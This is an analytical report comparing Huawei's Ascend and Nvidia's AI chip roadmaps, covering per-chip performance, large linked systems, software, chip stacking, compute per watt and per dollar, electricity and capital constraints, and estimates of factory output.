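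The gap has changed less when measured in years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, and considers the 970, due four years after the B200, the first Ascend to come close to it. On the new roadmap, the 960PR nearly matches the B200 in FP4 (8 PFLOPS against 9) in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200. In FP8, the 970 still falls 20% short of the B200 in 2028, and Huawei doesn't pass it until the 980 in 2029. Somala and Bye, writing a week after Huawei announced the faster schedule, still expected a lag of around four years.

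Chris McGuire made a more aggressive forecast in 2025, telling ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the chip Nvidia would make in the third quarter of 2027 would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's chip of the same year. If Rubin is still Nvidia's best chip that quarter, the lead will be 4.4 times in FP4 and 8.75 times in FP8. If Rubin Ultra arrives on time at twice Rubin's speed, the lead will be 8.8 times in FP4 and 17.5 times in FP8, still well short of 26.

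### How firm the plans are

Sources disagree on whether Rubin Ultra will arrive on time. Nvidia planned to sell it in a new rack called Kyber, which holds 144 chips. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because its midplane, a large circuit board, is hard to manufacture. According to The News' *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, Nvidia also dropped a stopgap that bolted two current racks together, after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout. Nvidia responded that its roadmap had not changed, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026), and its finance chief, Colette Kress, repeated in November that it was "on track".

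If SemiAnalysis is right that the new rack will be late, Nvidia would have to keep using its current 72-chip rack. That would limit how many Rubin Ultras it can link at full speed, but wouldn't make each chip slower. The reported memory cuts matter more for the per-chip gap. Early reports put Rubin Ultra's memory at 1 TB, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test versions with as little as 192 GB, less than Rubin's 288 GB, and with the older HBM4. Epoch AI therefore estimates Rubin Ultra's memory bandwidth at between 22 TB/s, no better than Rubin's, and 41 TB/s.

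The range for arithmetic is just as wide, from 35 to 70 PFLOPS in FP4. The median of 38 may prove too low. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die chip, and four dies could plausibly be twice as fast as Rubin's two. At 70 PFLOPS, Rubin Ultra would be 5 times as fast as the 970 in FP4 and nearly 10 times as fast in FP8.

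Feynman, which Nvidia plans for 2028, will probably widen the gap again. Epoch AI expects it to stack at least two layers of A16 logic, with more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, or 2.2 times Rubin's density. If speed rose only in proportion to density, Feynman would do about 78 PFLOPS in FP4 and 39 in FP8, making it about 5.6 and 11 times as fast as the 970. The FP8 lead would then be larger at the end of 2028 than at the start of 2027. This is a rough guess, because Nvidia has published no speed for the chip and heat may keep stacked logic from running at full clock speed.

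Huawei may also miss its targets. Its first card with the 950PR, the Atlas 350, delivers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and carries up to 112 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026), while the roadmap listed 2 PFLOPS and 128 GB. If the 960DT's computing performance also fell 22% short, Nvidia's lead in early 2027 would be about 11 times instead of 8.75 times.

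The 950DT reached Huawei's own cloud in August 2026, ahead of schedule. But some companies that ordered it that autumn will wait until the second half of 2027, according to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. The 960 will already be on sale by then, so a launch date is a poor guide to which chips customers have in their data centres.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Large models run across many chips that constantly exchange data, and slow links leave some of the chips' arithmetic speed unused. Designers therefore group chips into a scale-up domain, a set that shares the fastest links. Nvidia's domain is one rack of 72 chips. In a Blackwell rack, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others, even when all 72 are sending at the same time. Each chip can send only 100 GB/s outside the rack.

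Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs at 400 GB/s each, and like Nvidia's rack it lets every chip send at full speed at the same time. Its peak is about 290 PFLOPS in FP16, while 72 B200s reach 162 PFLOPS. Huawei's system is 1.8 times as fast as Nvidia's, even though each of its chips is only a third as fast, because it has more than five times as many chips. It also uses nearly four times the power. More than 1,000 systems based on the 910C were in use by September 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

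Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger and is meant to connect up to 8,192 chips. Huawei cannot link every pair of chips at full speed, so it arranges them in levels, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod of 1,024, and eight pods to the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data travelling between distant chips crosses several shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but has not published how fast two distant chips can communicate. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how well the full system would run a given model.

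The last column below shows how many Rubin chips would match each system's peak FP8 performance.

| System | Chips | FP8 peak (exaflops) | Equivalent in Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 1.26 | 72 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned maximum | 8,192 | 8.2 | about 470 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD, shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1.0 | about 60 |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD, announced September 2026 | 4,096 | 8.2 | about 470 |
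| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 42.5 | about 2,400 |

The largest Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, has less computing power than seven Rubin racks, and the version Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 has less than one. Tom's Hardware could not find the 8,192-chip version on Huawei's website. Google already links more chips in a pod than the largest Atlas 950 would, and each is more than four times as fast as Huawei's. Unlike the Atlas 950, Google's pods connect chips in a three-dimensional grid, in which speed also depends on where the chips sit.

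Huawei's published plans also include an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips, due in late 2027. The Atlas 960E, which it announced in September 2026, has 4,096 chips, and Huawei says it trains models with 10 trillion parameters up to 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950, according to DonanımHaber's *Huawei’nin hedefinde Nvidia’nın çip imparatorluğu var* (2026). Li reports in *Huawei Connect 2026* (2026) that the 960E uses near-packaged optics, which turn electrical signals into light right beside the processor so that they travel less far through copper.

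Big domains help most with memory. At 144 GB a chip, 8,192 Ascend 950DTs hold about 1,180 TB, against about 21 TB in a Rubin rack. Big domains suit mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves each chip with less to hold and compute. The messages between chips are tiny (96% are two bytes long, according to Huawei), so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how many messages it can handle. Huawei could make up for much of its chips' individual disadvantage on these models.

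However, linking chips cannot give a system more computing power than the chips have in total. McGuire said in the same interview that US government analysts had assumed China could link its chips with no loss. Their conclusion did not depend on the quality of the links, because the number of systems Huawei can build still depends on how many chips it can make.

### Software

Software determines how much of a chip's peak performance a developer gets. SemiAnalysis tested two model-serving programs on the same Nvidia rack and measured 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one and 9,228 with the other. Leading AI developers have used Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, for years and report the slow spots they find. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help,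 but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Huawei has since made the chips easier to program. Older Ascends needed code written for fixed blocks of data. The 950 also supports SIMT, in which a programmer writes instructions for one thread and the hardware runs many threads together. CUDA works the same way, so CUDA programs need less rewriting to run on the 950. Huawei has also opened CANN's source code (Huawei, 2026) and added support for widely used tools such as PyTorch.

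DeepSeek then tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) attributes much of the demand for the 950PR to V4 and reports that CANN has more than four million developers. More users should lead to better software, which would attract more users. Epoch AI thinks this loop could make the real performance of Huawei's chips improve faster than the specifications on their data sheets.

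There is some evidence that it has begun. UDN reports that the 950DT achieved about 30 to 40% of a B200's inference performance in DeepSeek's published results. On paper, the 950DT has 22% of the B200's arithmetic speed and 50% of its memory bandwidth, so this is about what a well-tuned chip should achieve. But Chinese media compared the results with Nvidia's published figures from its own tests, and the conditions may not match. The comparison also covers only inference, where Huawei has always been stronger than in training. Huawei's rotating chairman said the systems for training with the 950DT were still being tested, with volume supply due around the end of 2026.

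Better software can only improve performance so far, because no program can run a chip faster than its peak. In DeepSeek's earlier tests, the 910C reached 60% of an H100's performance, while the data sheets implied 76%. Closing that shortfall completely would make the 910C 1.27 times as fast, which is useful but small compared with a 9- or 17-fold hardware gap.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies using a method it calls LogicFolding. This splits a logic circuit across two or more dies and bonds them face to face, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same footprint. Some signals then travel through a short vertical connection instead of a long wire across the die, which allows a faster clock and wastes less power. LogicFolding needs hybrid bonding because the solder bumps that join the layers of ordinary stacked memory are too large and too far apart.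 Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly and fits many more connections into the same area.

Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its folded 2026 Kirin chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 54% more than the 2025 chip's 155 million. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed. Huawei plans to raise density slowly to 292 million in 2030, then sharply to 400 million in 2031, when it aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process. Stacking two layers of the 2025 chip would give at most 310 million, so reaching 400 million will require denser layers or more of them.

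An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds, and in a folded chip one layer traps the other's heat. Defects also compound, because a stack works only if both of its dies work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's Kirin example, 70% of phone dies work, so 49% of two-layer stacks would work if Huawei bonded the dies without testing them first. For dies the size of the Ascend 950's, 35% of dies and about 12% of stacks would work. Bonding only tested dies avoids most of that loss, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, including their defective dies.

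China has advantages here. Its packaging firms have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. Export controls don't cover most of the machines. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonder, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. The controlled tools mostly make vertical connections through the silicon, which Huawei will need to stack three or more layers.

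Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until the 990 in 2030, two years after Nvidia intends to stack logic in Feynman. Until then, Feynman would have nearly four times the transistor density of an unfolded Ascend. If the 990 reached the 292 million transistors per square millimeter that Huawei projects for its phone chips, Feynman would be about 1.7 times as dense. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia could be shipping Feynman's successor by 2030.

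## Projecting performance per watt and per dollar

Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B200 in FP8, but a company that switches to it does not get 3.9 times the compute, because each Rubin chip also uses more electricity and costs more. A data centre can draw only as much power as its connection allows, and its owner can spend only so much. The compute a company can install is the smallest of three amounts:

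$$\text{compute} = \min \begin{cases} \text{power} \times \text{performance per watt} \\ \text{budget} \times \text{performance per dollar} \\ \text{chips available} \times \text{performance per chip} \end{cases}$$

Performance per chip matters most to a company that can't get enough chips. A company short of power or money cares more about efficiency.

### A one-gigawatt site

A site that can draw one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, can supply only about 410 megawatts to its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that at peak load each watt of computing equipment needs another 0.4 watts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, here 1.4, is its power usage effectiveness (PUE). Ordinary processors, network switches and the links between chips also use power. With these included, a site needs 2.44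 watts for each watt its AI chips draw.

Large cloud companies report PUEs of 1.08 to 1.18, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. PUE is normally a yearly average, but a power connection has to cover the peak. Future savings are limited because the major AI labs already use very efficient buildings, as Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026*. Removing the 0.4 watts of overhead entirely would allow 1.4 times as many chips, a one-time gain.

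At a PUE of 1.4, the site has 714 megawatts for computing equipment. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, draws about 145 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The site can therefore power about 4,900 racks, or 355,000 chips. Each chip does about 5 PFLOPS in FP8, slightly more than a standalone B200, so the site holds about 0.90 million H100e.

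A real site gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, which uses Blackwell chips, at 1.11 million H100e on 946 megawatts of power for computing in August 2026. At the same ratio, 714 megawatts would support 0.84 million H100e.

The calculation for Rubin uses the power and cost of a chip plus its share of the rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimate that owning and running a chip, including electricity and the building, costs $1.84 an hour for the GB200 and $3.57 for Rubin. Their efficiency ratios also imply that a Rubin chip uses about 1.4 times as much power as a Blackwell chip, so the table assumes 200 kilowatts for a Rubin rack.

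| | GB200, full site | Rubin, full site | Rubin, on the GB200 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 355,000 | 257,000 | 183,000 |
| Site power | 1 GW | 1 GW | 0.71 GW |
| Cost per year | $5.7 billion | $8.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Compute (FP8) | 0.90 million H100e | 2.27 million H100e | 1.62 million H100e |

Rubin gives an owner 2.5 times as much compute for the same power and 1.8 times as much for the same money. The power figure depends on the assumed rack power, and would fall to 2.2 at 230 kilowatts.

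Both numbers also depend on the measure, as the gap between Nvidia and Huawei does. These are Rubin's gains over the GB200 on the same assumptions:

| | Per chip | Per watt | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| FP16 arithmetic | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.75 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Rubin is actually worse value than Blackwell for a developer who needs FP16.

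### Measured trends

The same site filled with H200s, from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, would hold about 540,000 chips, using ChinaTalk's figure of 10.6 kilowatts for an eight-chip server and its share of the network. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the site would have 0.54 million H100e. The site's computing power therefore grows by a factor of 1.7 from Hopper to Blackwell and 2.5 from Blackwell to Rubin. Together that is a factor of 4.2 in the four years since the H100 began shipping, or 43% a year.

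Longer datasets give similar rates. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that performance per watt on leading chips doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports the same 40% rate and adds that demand for compute has grown faster than efficiency. But the 2024 trend measured FP16, and FP16 performance per watt rises only about 1.9 times from the H100 to Rubin, or 18% a year. A forecaster who extends the 40% trend assumes either that FP16 gains speed up again or that developers keep moving to shorter formats.

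*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. FP16 performance per watt grew 55% a year for the best chip of each year, and FP16 performance per dollar grew 41% a year across all the chips. The best chips improved faster per watt than per dollar because their power draw rose 9% a year while their launch prices rose 23%.

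Some of that growth came from changes that Nvidia cannot repeat. Its chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for the older ones, and the switch to a shorter format raised the trend. The dedicated matrix units that Nvidia added in 2017 also raised it. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew far more slowly, at 5% to 8% a year, which suggests that a forecast for inference should use a much lower rate than a forecast for training.

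The performance buyers get per dollar depends on which chips they buy. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Because of such jumps, a forecast will look too pessimistic a year later if it starts just before a new generation arrives, and too optimistic if it starts just after.

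Spending on AI chips rose from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.63, and chips bought in 2025 gave 1.91 times the performance per dollar of those bought in 2024. Under the budget formula, these factors multiply, so buyers got 3.1 times as much new compute.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that new compute has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. With performance per dollar improving by a factor of 1.49 a year and performance per watt by 1.4, this implies that spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year and power by about 1.8. Most of the growth in compute thus comes from buying and powering more hardware, so a forecast that gets efficiency right can still be badly wrong about total compute.

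### Claims of 5, 10 and 30 times

Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, about twice the gain in the one-gigawatt example. Ibarra and colleagues give the same figure in their analysis of a test by CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek R1 model on a pre-production Rubin rack, testing only inference, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It used NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, and turned on every major software optimisation for both Rubin and Blackwell.

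CoreWeave reported a tenfold gain, but its baseline was Blackwell results from 2025, and Blackwell's software had improved a great deal since then. SiliconANGLE reported that CoreWeave had raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. When Ibarra and colleagues replaced the old results with their own Blackwell tests from July 2026, most of the tenfold gain disappeared.

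The size of the remaining gain depends on how quickly each user gets an answer. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. Larger batches produce more text in total, but each user waits longer. Operators who promise fast answers have to use small batches, and as batches shrink, Blackwell becomes very inefficient before Rubin does.

| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's gain per megawatt | Rubin's gain per dollar |
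|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| 200 | about 4 | about 3 |
| 300 | 5.4 | about 5 |

At 300 tokens per second, the Blackwell Ultra rack can barely run the model, which inflates the ratio. The older GB200 rack cannot reach that speed. Ibarra and colleagues say 150 tokens per second is about 50% faster than the premium "fast mode" that developers sell for their best models. Most users therefore get speeds at the low end of the table, where the measured gains are close to Rubin's gains in memory bandwidth (2.0 per watt and 1.4 per dollar).

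NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* later reported a much larger gain, with Rubin reaching up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra. The test used recorded sessions of AI agents writing code with the DeepSeek V4 Pro model. These sessions can build up hundreds of thousands of tokens of context, which favours Rubin's larger and faster memory. Nvidia ran the test itself and was still waiting for SemiAnalysis to review it. The figure is a maximum, taken at the point where the two systems differ most.

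For training, Nvidia claims a 3.5-fold gain per rack. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison of the racks, attributes this to work optimised for NVFP4 and guesses that most software will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast without changes. Because Rubin uses more power, the improvement per watt would be only 1.1 to 1.4 times. For the previous generation, Patel and Nishball (2025) concluded in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, from runs on more than 2,000 H100s, that such comparisons "are not as simple as Nvidia would have you believe".

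A forecast of total compute in H100e should therefore use the 2.5x figure from the FP8 calculation. The 5.4x figure applies only to unusually fast inference.

### How Huawei compares

Huawei compares better with Nvidia per dollar than per chip. Epoch AI puts the B300 at 0.34 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) per dollar in FP4 and the Ascend 950DT at 0.10, so Nvidia leads by a factor of 3.4, about half its lead in speed. The two tie on memory bandwidth at 0.2 GB/s per dollar. These figures assume prices of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, though there is no authoritative price for the 950DT. Huawei would have to sell it for about $6,000 to match the B300 per dollar in FP4. In FP8, where the B300 has less of an advantage, $9,000 would be enough.

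Rubin ended the tie in bandwidth per dollar, because it has 2.75 times the B300's bandwidth but costs about 1.5 times as much per hour to own. Nvidia now leads by roughly 1.8 times in bandwidth per dollar and nearly 6 times in FP4 per dollar.

Google and Amazon get even more performance per dollar from their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 gives 1.9 times as much as Nvidia's GB300, and Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much. These chips score higher partly because Epoch prices them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. But Google and Amazon do pay less, so comparing Huawei only with Nvidia understates how much compute an American budget can buy.

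Huawei is further behind on power. Its CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, 3.9 times as much as the GB200 rack, but does less than twice as much arithmetic. According to Tom's Hardware, it uses 2.3 times the power per FP16 operation and 1.8 times the power per unit of memory bandwidth. Those figures came from the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which now gives 2.5 and 1.9.

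Data centres show about the same difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power for computing. That is 0.48 H100e per kilowatt, while Colossus 2 has 1.18, or 2.5 times as much. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100e to build, and Colossus 2 about $32,000. Epoch estimates power partly from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and compute partly from the specifications of the chips it thinks are inside, so these ratios do not independently test the chips' efficiency.

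The difference in performance per watt will grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the site has about 112,000 Ascend 910Cs and 910Bs, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of other equipment. Another building at Horinger, due in early 2028, should hold about 76,000 950DTs on 135 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts each. At 0.51 H100e per chip, the building would have 0.28 H100e per kilowatt. The 910C's figure is higher only because Epoch rates that chip by its FP16 speed. The two chips are about equally efficient if both run 8-bit floating-point work. On the assumptions above, Rubin gives about 3.2 H100e per kilowatt, 11 times as much as the 950DT.

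### Whether cheap electricity makes up for weak chips

China generates more than 9,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, over twice as much as the United States. In 2024 it added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with 51 in the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. A common argument is that China's energy advantage cancels out this disadvantage, because China can simply install more chips and pay for the power.

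Patel and colleagues made a narrower argument in 2025. China, they wrote, has silicon constraints and no power constraints, so Huawei's poor efficiency is "relevant but not a limiting factor in China". The numbers support them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026: 430,000 of the 910C and 1.07 million of the two 950 versions. If every 950 draws 1.8 kilowatts, then

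$$430{,}000 \times 1.5 + 1{,}070{,}000 \times 1.8 \approx 2.6 \text{ million kilowatts},$$

or 2.6 gigawatts of computing power. With a PUE of 1.4, the data centres would need about 3.6 gigawatts. Running flat out all year, they would use about 32 terawatt-hours, or 0.35% of China's electricity. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, puts the share that all Chinese data centres use at 1.68%, which is about 150 terawatt-hours. Huawei's whole 2026 output would add about a fifth to that.

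The three largest American AI sites already use more power than Huawei's chips would. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,037 megawatts of power for computing at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, 946 at Colossus 2 and 824 at OpenAI's site in Abilene, a total of 2.8 gigawatts. Epoch AI compares the power needs of AI data centres worldwide to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. If the US accounts for about 72% of that power, as it does of new compute, American AI data centres need about 22 gigawatts.

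More electricity would not help China much, because it has too few chips to use it. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia that is meant to reach a gigawatt. At 1.8 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 400 megawatts including cooling, less than half of the site's planned power. How soon DeepSeek gets them depends on how many Huawei can make.

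Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. ChinaTalk compared a 400-megawatt data centre in each country over three years, with industrial power at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States. Electricity would cost about $350 million in China and just under $600 million in the United States. Hardware would cost $4.2 billion in China, for 520 CloudMatrix systems, and $5.6 billion in the United States, for 2,154 Blackwell racks. China would save more on construction, which would cost $2.4 billion there and $4 billion in the United States. But a CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much power per operation as a Blackwell rack, so electricity for the same amount of arithmetic costs about 50% more in China, even at two-thirds of the price per kilowatt-hour.

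ChinaTalk's comparison is more favorable to Huawei than one based on peak arithmetic because it assumes that memory bandwidth limits how fast both systems can train. On that basis, the American site does 1.9 times as much work at 1.5 times the cost, which is only about 1.3 times as much work per dollar. Rubin would widen that advantage.

Electricity could matter more if China's factories catch up. To match the 23 million H100e that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 45 million 950DTs, which would need roughly 115 gigawatts, including cooling. Running them all year would take about 11% of China's current electricity. China could probably build the power plants for that in a few years, but Huawei is making only 1.5 million chips a year.

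### If American power runs short

The United States could instead run short of power for its chips. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 would need about 17 gigawatts of site power if they were all GB200s and 23 gigawatts if they were all Rubins. Not all of them will go to American sites, but 17 gigawatts is a third of the generating capacity the United States added in 2024. Much of that new capacity was solar, which does not produce power around the clock.

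Suppose every new American chip has to wait six months for electricity and Chinese chips do not wait. If American compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the amount in use is what the United States would otherwise have had six months earlier, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$. The American lead over China, about 7 to 1 on Epoch's estimate of new compute since 2022, would shrink to about 4.6 to 1. If the delay stayed at six months, it would not shrink the lead any further.

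A permanent freeze on new power would be much worse. American companies could then add compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, which would increase their compute by at most 40% a year if efficiency kept improving at its long-run rate. If China doubled its compute every year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 7 to about 2.5 in three years and reach parity in about five and a half. Nothing close to a freeze has happened yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

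Developers have found ways around slow grid connections. Epoch AI notes that SpaceXAI powered Colossus 2 with natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Operators can also put more chips on the same connection, because chips rarely all draw full power at once. NVIDIA says its power-management software allows up to 40% more chips. American companies that cannot get power at home can install their chips in other countries, where the chips would still count as American compute by ownership.

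### Capital spending

Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. With GDP at around $31 trillion, that is about $430 billion a year. Epoch also projected in June that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building.

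Chinese companies spend much less than American ones, partly because they cannot buy the chips they want. ChinaTalk reported that Tencent cut its capital spending by 25% in one year because it lacked chips. Meanwhile, analysts expected the largest American cloud companies to raise theirs by more than 35% in 2026. Huawei was preparing for about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in all of 2026, while Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter from customers around the world.

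The US lead in spending understates its lead in compute, because American companies also buy better chips. Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion and Horinger $6.4 billion, 5.6 times as much, but Colossus 2 has 13.7 times as much compute. If, hypothetically, American companies outspent Chinese ones by 5 to 1 overall and the gap in cost per H100e were the same everywhere, they would add about 12 times as much compute. The actual multiple would be lower, because Chinese companies that buy or rent Nvidia chips get more compute for their money than Huawei's customers do.

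American spending could also slow. If it grows 35% a year and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, new compute will double each year rather than grow 2.5-fold. If investors become reluctant and spending stays flat, new compute will grow only 49% a year. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, who studied how Anthropic pays for its data centres, concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

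## Estimating what US and allied factories can produce

American companies want more AI chips than factories can make. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he had asked a large cloud company whether electricity would hold it back. The company told him that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier, and that its bottleneck was getting chips from TSMC. Forecasting American computing power for the next two or three years therefore mostly means estimating factory output.

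### The production formula

The compute that a factory's wafers yield depends on six numbers:

$$\text{compute} = \text{wafers} \times \frac{\text{dies per wafer} \times \text{yield}}{\text{dies per chip}} \times \text{packaging yield} \times \text{H100e per chip}$$

Suppose TSMC spends 10,000 wafers a month on Nvidia's Rubin, which uses a 3 nm process. These are the inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
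|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 60 | Geometry, explained below |
| Die yield | 65% | Near the middle of Epoch AI's range for advanced processes, 50–85% |
| Dies per chip | 2 | Rubin's design |
| Packaging yield | 90% | Assumed, a little below Epoch AI's 95–99% for simpler packages |
| H100e per chip | 8.84 | 17.5 PFLOPS in FP8 ÷ 1.979 for the H100 |

The yields come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its estimates of the components that AI chips use. Epoch also leaves out a 3 mm ring at the wafer's edge, so the usable circle is 294 mm across. The largest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 mm. A common approximation, with $d$ for the diameter and $A$ for the die's area, gives

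$$\frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}} \approx 57$$

dies per wafer. Drawing the grid by hand fits 64, so 60 is a fair middle value. The full sum is

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{60 \times 0.65}{2} \times 0.90 \times 8.84 \approx 1.55 \text{ million H100e a month.}$$

That is about 175,000 chips a month and 18.6 million H100e a year, four fifths of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. If the same number of wafers were used for B300s, at about 2.3 H100e each, they would produce about 4.8 million H100e a year.

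The inputs are uncertain, and changing them can move the estimate from 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100e a month. The lower figure assumes 57 dies per wafer, 50% die yield and 85% packaging yield, while the higher one assumes 64 dies per wafer, 85% die yield and 95% packaging yield. A check against 2025 suggests that the middle values are about right. At the example's rate of 17.5 finished chips per wafer, the 4.5 million chips that Nvidia sold that year would have taken about 256,000 wafers. Epoch's more detailed model implies about 283,000, including wafers for chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold.

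If packaging capacity or HBM runs short, the scarcest component sets the number of packages:

$$\text{packages} = \min \begin{cases} \text{good dies} \div \text{dies per chip} \\ \text{packaging wafers} \times \text{packages per wafer} \\ \text{HBM supply} \div \text{HBM per chip} \end{cases}$$

TSMC builds CoWoS packages on 300 mm wafers too. Rubin's two compute dies and eight memory stacks cover about 2,700 square millimetres, not counting the input/output dies and the gaps. If the whole package takes between 3,300 and 4,300 square millimetres, a wafer holds 12. The 195,000 packages in the example would then need about 16,000 packaging wafers a month, more than the number of logic wafers, and 56 million gigabytes of HBM, at 288 GB each. The table compares these needs with supply at the end of 2025, assuming HBM costs $15 a gigabyte.

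| Component | Needed each month | Supply at the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 10,000 | 133,000 from TSMC | 7.5% |
| CoWoS wafers | 16,000 | 70,000 | 23% |
| HBM | $0.84 billion | $3.7 billion | 23% |

If every 3 nm wafer went to Rubin, there would be enough dies for 2.6 million packages a month, but only enough packaging capacity for about 840,000 and enough HBM for about 860,000. The HBM figure assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte, and at that price the two limits are too close to tell which would be reached first. Epoch AI calls that price very conservative, however, and at anything above about $15.50, the same spending would buy fewer gigabytes and memory would run out first.

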